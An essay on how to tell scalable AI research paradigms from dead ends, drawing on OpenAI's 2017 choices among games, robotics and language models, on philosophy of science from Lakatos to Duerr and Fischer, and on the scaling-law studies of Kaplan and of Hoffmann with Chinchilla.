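# Telling scalable AI paradigms from dead ends before the evidence is decisive

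## The question and the background it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers pursue several broad approaches, or paradigms, at once. Each has its own methods, typical problems and idea of progress. Some keep improving for years as researchers add data, computing power and effort, while others improve for a while and then stall. Laboratories, funders and individual researchers have to commit years of work before anyone can show which kind they have chosen.

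Between about 2015 and 2021, AI laboratories faced this choice among game-learning programs, robots, and language models, which learn to predict text. Language models became the basis of the leading AI systems of 2026, but in 2017 that outcome was far from obvious.

OpenAI was then a nonprofit about a year and a half old that wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn any task a human can. In July 2017 it had 55 staff and 600 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI), according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during a legal dispute with Elon Musk, one of its founders. A year earlier, its projects included a household robot, an agent that understands language and a single agent that could play many games (OpenAI, 2016). Its leaders expected progress on any of them to help the others, and wrote that their current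 ideas "will not be enough". MIT Technology Review reported a similar hope for Universe, OpenAI's collection of more than a thousand games and other environments, where an algorithm might learn skills that carry over to robotics and language.

By the summer of 2017 each project had produced a result. A program for the video game Dota 2 had beaten the laboratory's best test player in the one-on-one version, though people could still defeat it by playing oddly. The robotics team had a new algorithm that quickly learned simple tasks, and the team promised that within six months a robot hand would solve a Rubik's cube, spin a pen or rotate a pair of Chinese balls. The language researchers had trained a network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and it had come to track whether a review was favourable. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the researchers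 were very surprised, and that results were weaker on long documents and on text unlike reviews.

Ilya Sutskever, the research director, sent Musk a progress update that June with headings for compute, Dota, new games, robotics and self-play (agents that improve by competing with each other), but none for predicting text. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and redacted parts of them, so the missing heading is weak evidence of how the laboratory ranked its projects. Still, someone reading the update would have been unlikely to pick language as the winner. A month later Sutskever forecast that within three years "robotics should be completely solved".

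The projects also competed for computing power. Sutskever estimated that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly, and that winning the full five-against-five game of Dota would take fewer experiments, each at least ten times larger. A laboratory that concentrates its machines on a few large experiments cannot test every idea fairly. Sam Altman, another founder, recalled in OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025) that it was then "difficult to figure out what specifically to work on".

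### How the systems learn

All three projects used neural networks. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, and each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its weight. To train a network, a developer feeds in an example, such as a photograph, and the network computes an output, such as the label "cat". A formula called the loss measures how far that output is from the right answer. An algorithm then calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the rate at which the loss changes as *w* changes, and η is a small step size.

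After many repetitions, a successful network also gives good answers on examples that were not in its training data. During training, it forms internal patterns that nobody wrote by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network, where the first layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces or objects.

This procedure needs a right answer to compare with. People can supply one by labelling each example, but that is slow and expensive, and in 2017 OpenAI's researchers thought it feasible only for important problems such as machine translation or speech recognition. The three approaches mattered partly because each seemed to offer a way around that limit.

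Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a score, called the reward, and the algorithm makes the actions that led to a high score more likely. Games suit this method because they have a built-in score and the agent can play as often as the available computers allow. The method works badly where rewards are rare, since an agent that presses keys at random and never scores has nothing to learn from. OpenAI's robotics team also used reinforcement learning, and did much of the training in simulation. The model that controlled its best-known robot hand had 13,000 years of practice, which no physical hand could have supplied.

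Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training. A language model is pretrained by predicting what comes next in a passage of text. The passage itself contains the answer, so nobody has to label the data. OpenAI's first GPT model learned from about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, according to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023). Developers then refine the pretrained model with a smaller set of chosen examples or with reinforcement learning, so pretraining and reinforcement learning can be successive stages as well as competing approaches.

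Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. It depends on how many chips are used, how fast they are and how long they run. The network trained on Amazon reviews took one month on four GPUs. OpenAI's 600 GPUs could have done the same calculation in about five hours if the work had divided perfectly among them, which it rarely does. By Sutskever's account, until shortly before 2017 extra chips let a laboratory run more experiments but could not make a single large one run faster. New techniques then let a laboratory run an experiment a hundred times bigger than one machine could handle, in comparable time, so the size of an experiment came to depend largely on how much the laboratory could spend.

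### What "scalable" and "dead end" mean

An approach is scalable if it keeps improving usefully as researchers add compute, data or effort. It is a dead end if, under the conditions of the time, its gains stop short of its goal however much of these they add. Both terms make sense only for a stated goal, budget and date.

The end of OpenAI's robotics work shows that the decision to continue with an approach can depend heavily on the goal. The company stopped the work in October 2020, and its cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later explained why in a podcast, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* reported. He still believed strongly in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued with it, but he said some components were missing for a company that wanted AGI. The same results supported opposite decisions for companies with different goals. However,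 Zaremba was explaining a choice already made, and VentureBeat also pointed to a more ordinary motive, which was that robotics is expensive and OpenAI had by then begun to sell access to its language models.

Budgets differ between institutions at any one time. In June 2017 Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to compete had grown ten- to a hundredfold. A method that becomes useful only at that size may be scalable for Google but a dead end for a university department that doesn't have enough machines.

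Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher, worked within the Universe project on an agent that would operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the attempt had come "way too early". Rewards were too sparse for the agent to learn anything. Developers now train such agents successfully, but they start from a pretrained language model. So the project was a dead end with the methods of its day, though its goal was sound. Karpathy is judging with hindsight, and nobody in 2016 could have looked up what the project lacked.

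### The four outcomes of a decision

A laboratory can back an approach or drop it, and with proper support the approach would have either worked or failed. If the laboratory backs an approach that works, it gains the result, minus what the same people would have achieved on other work. If it drops one that would have failed, it saves the effort but may never learn that it was right.

Backing an approach that fails uses up money, machine time and years of people's careers that could have gone to an alternative. Everyone can see this error, and it often leaves behind something useful, such as tools, trained staff or a technique that serves another project. Dropping an approach that would have worked means losing the result, or at least the lead. If another laboratory continues the work, the loss is a delay and perhaps a market. If nobody does, the loss may never be noticed, because abandoned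 work produces no further evidence. A funder who learns only from visible failures will therefore tend to become too cautious.

How the two errors trade off depends on their sizes. Let *p* be the chance that the approach works, *B* the gain if it does, and *C* the loss if it does not, both measured against the next-best use of the same resources. Backing then pays on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as

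*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

In an invented example, a laboratory would gain nine times as much from success as it would lose from failure, so it would break even at a 10% chance of success. If the gain and loss were equal, the chance would have to exceed 50% for the approach to be worth backing. A laboratory can thus be right to back something it expects to fail. The formula is crude, because nobody in 2017 knew the chance, the gain or the loss well, and because a laboratory can also back an approach in part, or for a year, and then reassess it.

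### When evidence decides, and the price of waiting for it

Evidence is decisive when no further result one could reasonably expect would change the choice. Decisive evidence of success is fairly easy to describe. A system achieves the goal itself, not just a good score on a test that stands in for it, within budget and under conditions fixed in advance, and other teams can repeat the result.

Failure is harder to establish, because an unsuccessful attempt shows only that one version failed on one budget. Calling an approach a dead end with confidence requires an explanation of what blocks it and a reason to think no feasible variant will avoid the problem. Neural networks show how a promising approach can be dismissed too early. Karpathy remembers them as a niche subject when he began working on them, and in July 2017 Sutskever wrote that they had been right all along and had needed modern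 hardware. He also suggested that slow computers might account for all past failures to build AGI. That may be so, but without some limit, the same argument could be used to excuse any failure.

Decisive evidence comes from working on a paradigm, so if every laboratory waits for it, none will appear. Entering the field can also become more expensive in the meantime. The 2017 language experiment needed four GPUs. That July, Sutskever wanted to expand OpenAI's cluster to 5,000 GPUs, with equipment costing up to $12 million. By early 2026, developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

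Latecomers can save money by training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation, but somebody must already have built the stronger model, and distillation does not by itself advance the frontier. Governments face a similar problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". A policymaker who acts early may choose a useless or harmful measure, while one who waits for conclusive proof may leave society exposed.

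### The three bets in outline

The table gives the main dates. Many of the earlier ones come from *Timeline of OpenAI*, a wiki page, and the last robotics date comes from *OpenAI abandons robotics research* (Oitzman, 2021). More recently, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind model that links vision and language to a robot's movements. A humanoid robot used it, together with a companion model, to sort metal brackets on working Mercedes-Benz production lines. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the success rate as 96% but says Google had not disclosed the number of trials. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, as he discusses in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

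| Bet | Dated events | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning in games | About 2013: agents learn Atari games. March 2016: DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1. December 2016: OpenAI releases Universe. August 2017: OpenAI's program beats top players at one-against-one Dota 2. | Developers use reinforcement learning to refine pretrained models; Oak Lab pursues learning from experience. |
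| Robotics | June 2016: OpenAI sets the goal of a household robot. 2017: its robot repeats a task after one demonstration. October 2019: its robot hand solves a Rubik's cube in 20% to 60% of attempts. October 2020: OpenAI stops the work. July 2021: the news becomes public. | Humanoid robots sort parts in a factory pilot. |
| Language modelling | April 2017: OpenAI publishes the Amazon review result. 2018: first GPT. 2019: GPT-2. 2020: GPT-3. 2021: Codex, a version of GPT-3 for computer code. | Language models underlie the leading general-purpose systems. |

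Someone choosing among these bets in 2017 would first have needed a standard, including a decision about whether to ask which approach was right or only which deserved work. Without a standard, it is too easy to notice the signals that favour the approach one already likes. The next steps are to read the signals from an unfinished approach, weigh them using only what people knew at the time, and check them against earlier approaches that looked just as promising and failed. After that comes dividing money and people. One can then apply the method to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment is the harder case because researchers have few agreed measures of success and no finished history to check a judgement against.

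## Choosing a standard: what philosophers of science advise

Since the 1960s, philosophers of science have argued over how to judge a line of research before it has clearly succeeded or failed, a problem much like the one OpenAI faced in 2017. They wrote mostly about rival theories in physics, astronomy and biology, so their standards need some adapting to apply to a method for training robots.

### Lakatos: judge the series, not the single theory

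Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, was puzzled that scientists don't always follow the rule set out by Karl Popper, the most influential philosopher of science of the time. Popper held that scientists should give up a theory once observation contradicts it. Copernicus's view that the Earth circles the Sun implies a small yearly shift in the positions of nearby stars, yet astronomers kept that view for nearly three centuries without finding the shift. Under Popper's rule, they should have given up this correct idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts that the shift was too small for their instruments, and nobody detected it until 1838.

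Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme, by which he meant a series of theories that share a hard core of assumptions their supporters will not give up. In Newton's programme, the hard core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. To predict what will appear in the night sky, an astronomer has to combine these laws with assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the planets, and about how the atmosphere bends light. Supporters can adjust these additional assumptions, which Lakatos called the protective belt.

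Let *H* be the hard core, *A* the added assumptions and *O* the observation they jointly imply. If *O* fails to appear, logic gives

(*H* and *A*) implies *O*; not *O*; therefore not (*H* and *A*).

Something in the combination is false, but the argument does not show which part. Lakatos's negative heuristic is the rule that supporters should keep *H* and revise *A*. The positive heuristic is a partly worked-out set of hints about how to revise *A*. For instance, when a planet strayed from its expected path, a Newtonian would look for an unseen body pulling on it and calculate where that body must be.

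If followed without limit, this would let supporters excuse anything, so Lakatos added a test. A programme is theoretically progressive if each new theory in the series predicts something its predecessor did not, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions come true. A programme that is not both is degenerating. A prediction is novel only if neither a rival programme nor common opinion would have led anyone to expect it. Lakatos also gave no credit for a series of disconnected patches, even when some led to true predictions, because the programme's own plan had not suggested them.

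In his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave Halley's comet as an example. Before Newton, most people took comets for warnings from God, and a little-known theory of Kepler's held that they travelled in straight lines. Neither view gave any reason to expect a particular comet to return. In Newton's theory, some comets travel in closed ellipses, and Edmond Halley worked out that the comet of 1682 was one of them and would return around the end of 1758. It did, after both he and Newton had died. Lakatos exaggerated when he claimed that Halley had calculated the time "to the minute" from a brief stretch of the path. Halley also relied on records of similar comets in 1531 and 1607, and his date was approximate, but no rival theory would have led to the same forecast.

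Lakatos's colleague Elie Zahar proposed that a known fact should count as novel if rivals do not predict it and nobody devised the hard core to explain it, and Lakatos accepted the change. For example, astronomers had known about an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit for more than fifty years when Einstein's theory of gravity accounted for it in 1915, although he had designed the theory for other problems. For AI, this means that a high score on an old test can count in a method's favour if its developers did not build the method around that test.

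By this standard, the robotics team made a proper prediction in 2017 when it promised a dexterous hand within six months, though the Rubik's cube part took more than two years. The language researchers had predicted nothing. They were surprised that their network had learned to tell whether a review was favourable, and Lakatos gave no credit for explaining a chance discovery afterwards. The result would begin to count for language modelling only when someone used it to forecast correctly what a larger model could do.

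### How long to wait

Lakatos warned against applying the test too early. A programme's predictions may not start to succeed for decades, so "one must treat budding programmes leniently". The history of the neutrino shows what leniency can involve. Around 1930, physicists found that electrons leaving certain atomic nuclei seemed to carry too little energy, and Niels Bohr was ready to conclude that energy is not always conserved. Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle carried away the missing energy, and in 1933–34 Enrico Fermi built a theory on that idea.

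According to Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Fermi's theory at first had no striking success and contradicted the available measurements, especially those on the radioactive substance that physicists then studied most. Nobody could have seen a serious sign of progress in 1936, yet Bohr changed sides and publicly endorsed the theory. Physicists later learned that the substance was a special case. Bohr's support was premature by Lakatos's standards, and Lakatos thought that later events had saved Bohr from humiliation. A funder who strictly applied those standards in 1936 would not have backed Fermi or the neutrino.

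A degenerating programme can also recover. Lakatos wrote that an opponent who lags badly behind "may still stage a comeback". In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with him, argued that environmental explanations of differences in average IQ between groups were degenerating, compared with hereditary ones. Thirteen years later, after Lakatos's death, James Flynn showed that later generations scored far higher than their parents and grandparents, a gap that heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the case as a self-inflicted embarrassment for Lakatos.

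Paul Feyerabend, Lakatos's friend and critic, argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* that a standard this patient forbids nothing. What looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance, so the standard has practical force only with a time limit. Without one, Feyerabend thought, it was a "verbal ornament". But any limit is open to the objection Lakatos had made against Popper: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

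Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused appraisal with advice. A philosopher can say how a programme is doing without telling anyone to leave it. In his view, scientists may stick with a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, so long as they do not deny its poor record. He wanted that record kept and displayed in public. He thought it "perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. He added that journals should reject such scientists' papers and research foundations should refuse them money.

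That addition undoes much of the reply, because telling foundations to refuse money is advice, and where research is expensive, no other advice has more effect. A salaried theorist can work on an unfashionable idea for twenty years, but a robotics team cannot revive its program without robots. Lakatos conceded that such decisions call for common sense and may be controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no developed answer to Feyerabend in Lakatos's surviving letters and describes the problem as still open.

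Philosophers seem unlikely to find a general time limit. A funder can still set one for its own project by writing down, before the work starts, what it should achieve, by when and at what cost. If the money runs out before the goal is met, the funder can stop without declaring the idea false. It can answer Feyerabend's question by saying that the next year's money would do more good elsewhere. But this is a judgement about spending, whereas Lakatos had offered a standard for good science.

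### Accepting an idea and working on it

In 1977 the American philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory from pursuing it. To accept a theory is to treat it as if it were true, as doctors do when they rely on one to decide whether a drug is safe enough to give to a volunteer. To pursue a theory is to work on it, which a scientist can do without believing it. Laudan drew the distinction because new theories are always less tested than established ones, and scientists could not reasonably start work on a new theory if they had to accept it first.

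According to Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, Laudan held that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most problems, with important ones counting for more. But he thought they may always reasonably pursue whichever research tradition is solving problems fastest, even if it has solved fewer overall.

Suppose programme A has solved 40 problems, 1 of them last year, and programme B has solved 6, 5 of them last year. If the problems are equally important, Laudan advises accepting A and pursuing B. For example, a hospital that needs working software this month should buy the product based on A, while a student choosing a topic for the next five years should consider B.

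The advice depends on very little data. If both programmes were solving problems at the same rate, each of last year's six solutions would have been equally likely to come from either. The probability that B produced at least five of them would then be (6 + 1)/2⁶ = 7/64, or about 11%, so its five-to-one lead last year could easily be luck. Even if the difference in rates is real and lasts, B needs 8.5 years to catch up, since 6 + 5*t* = 40 + *t* when *t* = 8.5.

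B's rate is also unlikely to last if its supporters began with the easy problems, as people usually do. If B's yearly count falls by a fifth each year, from 5 to 4, then to 3.2 and so on, all its future solutions add up to 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20, and its total never passes 26. If the goal is 40, B is a dead end, even though it looked like the faster programme last year.

A third difficulty is that the rate depends on how many people are working. If B has 50 researchers and A has two, A solved half a problem per person last year and B solved a tenth of one. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, illustrate this with general relativity. Physicists worked on it intensively for about a decade after 1915, then mostly turned to more fashionable subjects. The field stagnated from the mid-1920s to the mid-1950s, then revived with great success. Anyone who required a high rate of progress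 would have given up on it in 1940. A new approach also has no rate yet. Laudan's distinction is worth keeping, but the rate of progress he used to judge pursuit is only one piece of evidence.

Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who made "paradigm" a common word, thought that scientists who take up a new paradigm early must trust its promise, often "in defiance of the evidence". He also listed five qualities that scientists look for in a theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is the ability to reveal new phenomena or connections. Scientists share these values but interpret and weigh them differently, so they can reasonably disagree. Copernicus's system, for example, gave a simpler general picture of how the planets move than the Earth-centred system did, but it made their exact positions no easier to calculate.

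Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, takes Kuhn's idea further. He argues that many disputes that seem to be about which theory is better now are really about which will be better later or which questions matter most. In 2017 a specialist in games and a specialist in language could have agreed on every published result and still chosen different work, and more data about current performance would not have settled their disagreement. Kuhn was probably right about how scientists choose, but an appraiser still needs a way to judge whether a paradigm's promise is well founded or merely attractive.

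### Weighing gains against costs

Duerr and Fischer treat pursuing an idea as an investment under uncertainty, a view they take from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce noticed that hypotheses are plentiful but that testing each one takes time, energy and money. An idea is worth pursuing to the extent that what researchers can expect to learn from it justifies the resources needed to work on it.

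The previous section's formula for backing an approach treated failure simply as a loss. A failed project can also teach something, and a small change makes room for that. Let *p* be the chance of success, *S* the value of what success would teach, *F* the value of what failure would teach, and *c* the cost. The expected value of the project is then

*V* = *pS* + (1 − *p*)*F* − *c*.

A project has absolute pursuit-worthiness if its expected gains justify its costs, which here means that *V* is above zero. Comparative pursuit-worthiness depends on the alternatives. The comparison is simple when two projects have the same cost or the same expected gain, but usually they differ in both, and someone has to weigh gains against costs. A project can therefore be worth pursuing in absolute terms but not in comparison with the alternatives, which was roughly the case with OpenAI's robotics work, by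 Zaremba's account.

In practice nobody can put reliable numbers into the formula, and Duerr and Fischer do not ask for them. They look for signs that an idea will develop qualities like those on Kuhn's list, and leave the weighing to impartial people who know the science. The weights used on a new case must also give sensible results on familiar cases. Someone who counts slow progress heavily against an approach should check whether the same weighting would have led them to reject general relativity. This requirement constrains judgment, but competent judges can meet it and still disagree.

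Some projects are worth doing whatever the result. Before 2012, physicists expected the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, either to find the Higgs boson, a particle their main theory required, or to rule it out. They would have learned a great deal either way, and Fischer reports that some thought ruling it out would have been more interesting. He calls this a no-lose situation. In the formula, it arises when *S* and *F* are both greater than *c*, because *V* is then positive for every *p*.

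Suppose a project costs 2 units, would yield 10 if it succeeded, and has a 10% chance of success. If the team would learn something worth 3 from failure, the expected value is 1 + 2.7 − 2 = 1.7. If it would learn nothing, the expected value is 1 − 2 = −1. Fischer adds a necessary condition, that the outcome must decide the question. AI experiments often don't meet it, since a disappointing training run may only show that the network was too small or the settings were poor. A team can come closer by deciding beforehand how large an attempt it would consider fair and what score would count as failure. Even then, the project may not be worth funding, because a rival project could yield more knowledge for the same money.

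Another way to judge a pursuit is to ask whether anyone could fairly criticise it. In 2022 the philosophers Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa described pursuit-worthiness in terms of obligations and prohibitions, which depend on the merits and flaws of a research question and on what the scientists are able to do. This works well as a first filter. For example, a university group that tries to train the world's largest model with eight GPUs is open to criticism, even if its idea is good.

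DiMarco and Khalifa's standard is less helpful when several defensible projects compete. Duerr and Fischer object that nearly every project has drawbacks, and that DiMarco and Khalifa do not explain how to weigh these against a project's merits. They would also treat a missing ability as a drawback. If nobody on a team can yet build a simulator, they would consider what it would take to learn how or to hire someone who can. That seems right for AI laboratories, which can buy many of the abilities they lack.

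### Do the standards fit machine learning?

Lakatos and Laudan had theories in mind, but a neural network trained to play Dota 2 is not a theory. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, suggest using the model-type as the unit of analysis instead. Neural networks are one model-type. Others include decision trees, which sort cases by a sequence of simple questions, and support vector machines, which separate categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them. Researchers commit themselves to a model-type much as Lakatos's scientists commit themselves to a hard core. They expect its successes to spread to other problems, and when it fails they adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data or compute.

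A model-type contains no hypotheses that could be true or false, so Lakatos's test can apply only to claims people make about it. A good example comes from ImageNet, a yearly contest in labelling photographs. In 2011, when no neural networks were entered, the best program had an error rate of 25.8%. In 2012 the only neural network entered cut that to 16.4%, about ten percentage points better than the runner-up. The winning team, which included Sutskever, wrote that they could improve their results "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

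That was a forecast in Lakatos's sense. Many specialists would not have made it, and it tied the excuse "not enough compute" in advance to a result that more compute would have to produce. Error rates kept falling, although better network designs helped as well as better hardware. The same excuse, offered after a failure and without a forecast, would have been a sign of degeneration.

A harder difficulty for Laudan's tests is that somebody has to decide which problems to count. If one method labels 80% of images correctly after training on a thousand examples and 85% after a million, while another goes from 60% to 95%, then which is better depends on how many examples the judge allows. Dotan and Milli argue that something like this happened with ImageNet. Its 2010 contest had more than 1.4 million images, against fewer than 20,000 in the better-established contest of the day. Neural networks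 do best with plenty of data and compute. Their victory persuaded researchers that progress would come from more of both, and that methods should therefore compete under those conditions. A team in Switzerland had already won four other image contests with neural networks in 2011 and 2012, but those wins had far less influence.

They also argue that the choice of measure involves social and political values. A contest that rewards accuracy regardless of the resources used favours organisations that can afford large computers, and it does not penalise their energy use. Large collections of data about people raise privacy questions. Someone who cares about these things may prefer to measure accuracy per unit of energy, or accuracy from small datasets, and may therefore rank the methods differently.

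Dotan and Milli are right that there is no neutral measure for choosing between model-types, but once a measure is chosen, the results are not a matter of taste. After the judges had chosen their photographs and scoring rule, an error rate of 16.4% was better than one of 25.8%, even for people who disliked neural networks. Values come in when someone picks the goal and the budget, so an appraiser who has stated both openly has already made most of the contested choice. The appraiser still has to check that the measure tracks the goal and was not chosen because the favoured method does well on it.

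### Questions for an appraiser

Someone deciding where to put years of work is choosing what to pursue, so the best overall frame is a comparison of a project's expected gains with the resources it would take. Of these standards, only this one accounts for both the resources and the alternatives. Lakatos's record of predictions and Laudan's rate of progress then serve as evidence about one part of that comparison, the chance of success. The questions below follow that division, and an appraiser should write down and date the answers before the next results arrive.

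| Standard | Questions to ask |
|---|---|
| Lakatos | What did supporters forecast that their rivals would not have, and did it happen? After the last failure, did their explanation lead to a new forecast? |
| Feyerabend's objection | What result, date and sum of money would end the work, and did anyone fix them before it began? |
| Laudan | Is the choice about what to use now or what to work on? How many problems has the approach solved lately for each person and unit of compute, and were they the easy ones? |
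| Kuhn | Do supporters and critics disagree about present results, about future ones, or about which problems matter? |
| Duerr and Fischer | What would success teach, what would failure teach, and what would each cost? What else could the same people do? |
| DiMarco and Khalifa | Does the project have a flaw, or the team lack an ability, that would make starting it indefensible? |
| Dotan and Milli | Who chose the measure, and which approach does it favour? Would the ranking change with less data or a smaller budget? |

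## Reading a performance curve before it is complete

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to compute, data or model size. Supporters of an unfinished approach can use one to forecast its performance at scale, instead of blaming weak results on too little compute. Researchers train several small systems, fit a formula to their scores, and calculate what a much larger system should achieve. However, two formulas can fit the small systems' scores equally well and give very different predictions for the large one.

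### Two curves through the same points

For language models, researchers usually plot the loss on text the model did not see in training. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, so a lower loss is better. Researchers also quote the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 4.0 is a perplexity of about 55, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 55 equally likely tokens.

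The simplest scaling law is a power law:

*L* = *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, *a* is the loss at one unit of compute, and the exponent *b* sets how steeply the loss falls. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10⁻ᵇ, so the points form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Taken literally, this formula lets the loss fall towards zero. Real text is never fully predictable, so a more realistic version adds a floor:

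*L* = *E* + *a* · *C*⁻ᵇ

*E* is the loss that remains however much compute researchers add. Now *a* is the size of the removable part of the loss at one unit of compute, and *b* is how fast that part shrinks.

Suppose the loss is 4.0 at 1 unit of compute and 3.6 at 10. A pure power law and a power law with a floor of 2.5 can both fit these two points exactly. With the pure power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.9, so *b* is about 0.046. With the floor, the part of the loss above 2.5 falls from 1.5 to 1.1, so each tenfold increase multiplies that part by 0.733, and *b* is about 0.135.

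| Units of compute | Pure power law | Floor of 2.5 | Error at which a pure power law could still fit every point so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.31 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 3.09 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 2.62 | 2.93 | 1.8% |
| 100,000 | 2.36 | 2.82 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.13 | 2.73 | 3.4% |

At a million units, the perplexity would be about 8 on one curve and 15 on the other. Other floors also fit the two points, because two measurements can't determine three unknowns. A floor of 2.0, for instance, gives a loss of 2.52 at a million units.

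More measurements help, but more slowly than the widening gap suggests, because the first two measurements also contain errors and a power law can tilt slightly to fit each new one. To account for this, the last column assumes that the true curve has the floor and gives the smallest measurement error, in either direction, that would let some pure power law fit all the results up to that point. If each measurement may be off by 1%, the runs at 100 and 1,000 units can't rule out a pure power law, and the team needs a third additional run at 10,000 units, which takes a thousand times the compute of the largest run it began with. With errors of 2% it needs four additional runs, and with 3% it needs five. Ruling out a pure power law shows only that the curve bends, and locating the floor takes still more data.

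### Three studies of scaling

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) showed that such curves appear in several fields. The team, at Baidu, used roughly 50 years of GPU time to train networks for translation, language modelling, image labelling and speech recognition. They varied the amount of training data and searched for the best model size for each amount. For models that predict words, the training sets ranged from 0.1% to 40% of a standard billion-word collection.

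Error fell as a power law in all four fields. Most theories had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the team measured 0.30 for speech, 0.31 for images and only 0.066 for word prediction. With those exponents, halving the error in speech takes about ten times the data, while halving the loss in word prediction would take about 39,000 times. Ranking the four fields by steepness in 2017 would have put word prediction last. That would have been a mistake, partly because the fields used different scores and steepness doesn't measure the value of a lower score.

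Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, did similar work at OpenAI with Transformers, the network design behind the GPT models. Their models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and their datasets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. They fitted pure power laws, with exponents of 0.076 for model size, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, close to the rate in the example above. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude. They saw no sign of a floor in the loss, but wrote that performance "must flatten out eventually".

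"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also recommended that a laboratory with ten times the compute make its model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much data.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They found that model size and data should grow equally, so ten times the compute should go to about 3.2 times as much of each. To test this forecast, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. An earlier model, Gopher, had used the same compute on 280 billion parameters and, according to *EfficientLLM* (2025), about 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU,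 a broad multiple-choice test, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

### Why the advice changed and the trend survived

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the 2020 error to using results from early in training, while the models were still improving. This favoured large models that trained briefly. Most of the 2020 runs also followed the same 250,000-step schedule, which gradually reduced the learning rate to zero. The loss partway through such a run is worse than the final loss of a run planned to end there, so the comparison between short and long training was unfair.

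Kaplan and colleagues probably contributed to this too by leaving embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, out of their parameter counts. The omitted parameters are about 16 times as numerous as the counted ones in a two-layer model 128 units wide, but only about 5% as numerous in a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters. The counted size therefore rose much faster than the real size, which made the best model size seem to grow faster with compute than it did.

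None of this broke the smooth trend, and the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues used helps to explain why. *Algorithmic progress in language models* sets it out, here with two of the constants renamed:

*L* = *E* + *u*/*N*ᵅ + *v*/*D*ᵝ

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The middle term is the loss from limited model size, and the last is the loss from limited data. Training takes about 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed compute budget *C*, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when *N* grows in proportion to *C* raised to the power β/(α + β). If α and β are about equal, that power is about one half, which matches the 2022 advice. Substituting the best *N* and *D* into the formula gives the power law with a floor again, with *b* = αβ/(α + β).

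A laboratory that followed the 2020 advice would also have seen a smooth curve. But its data term would have shrunk too slowly, making the curve higher and flatter than necessary. The laboratory could then have mistaken a limit of its recipe for a limit of language modelling.

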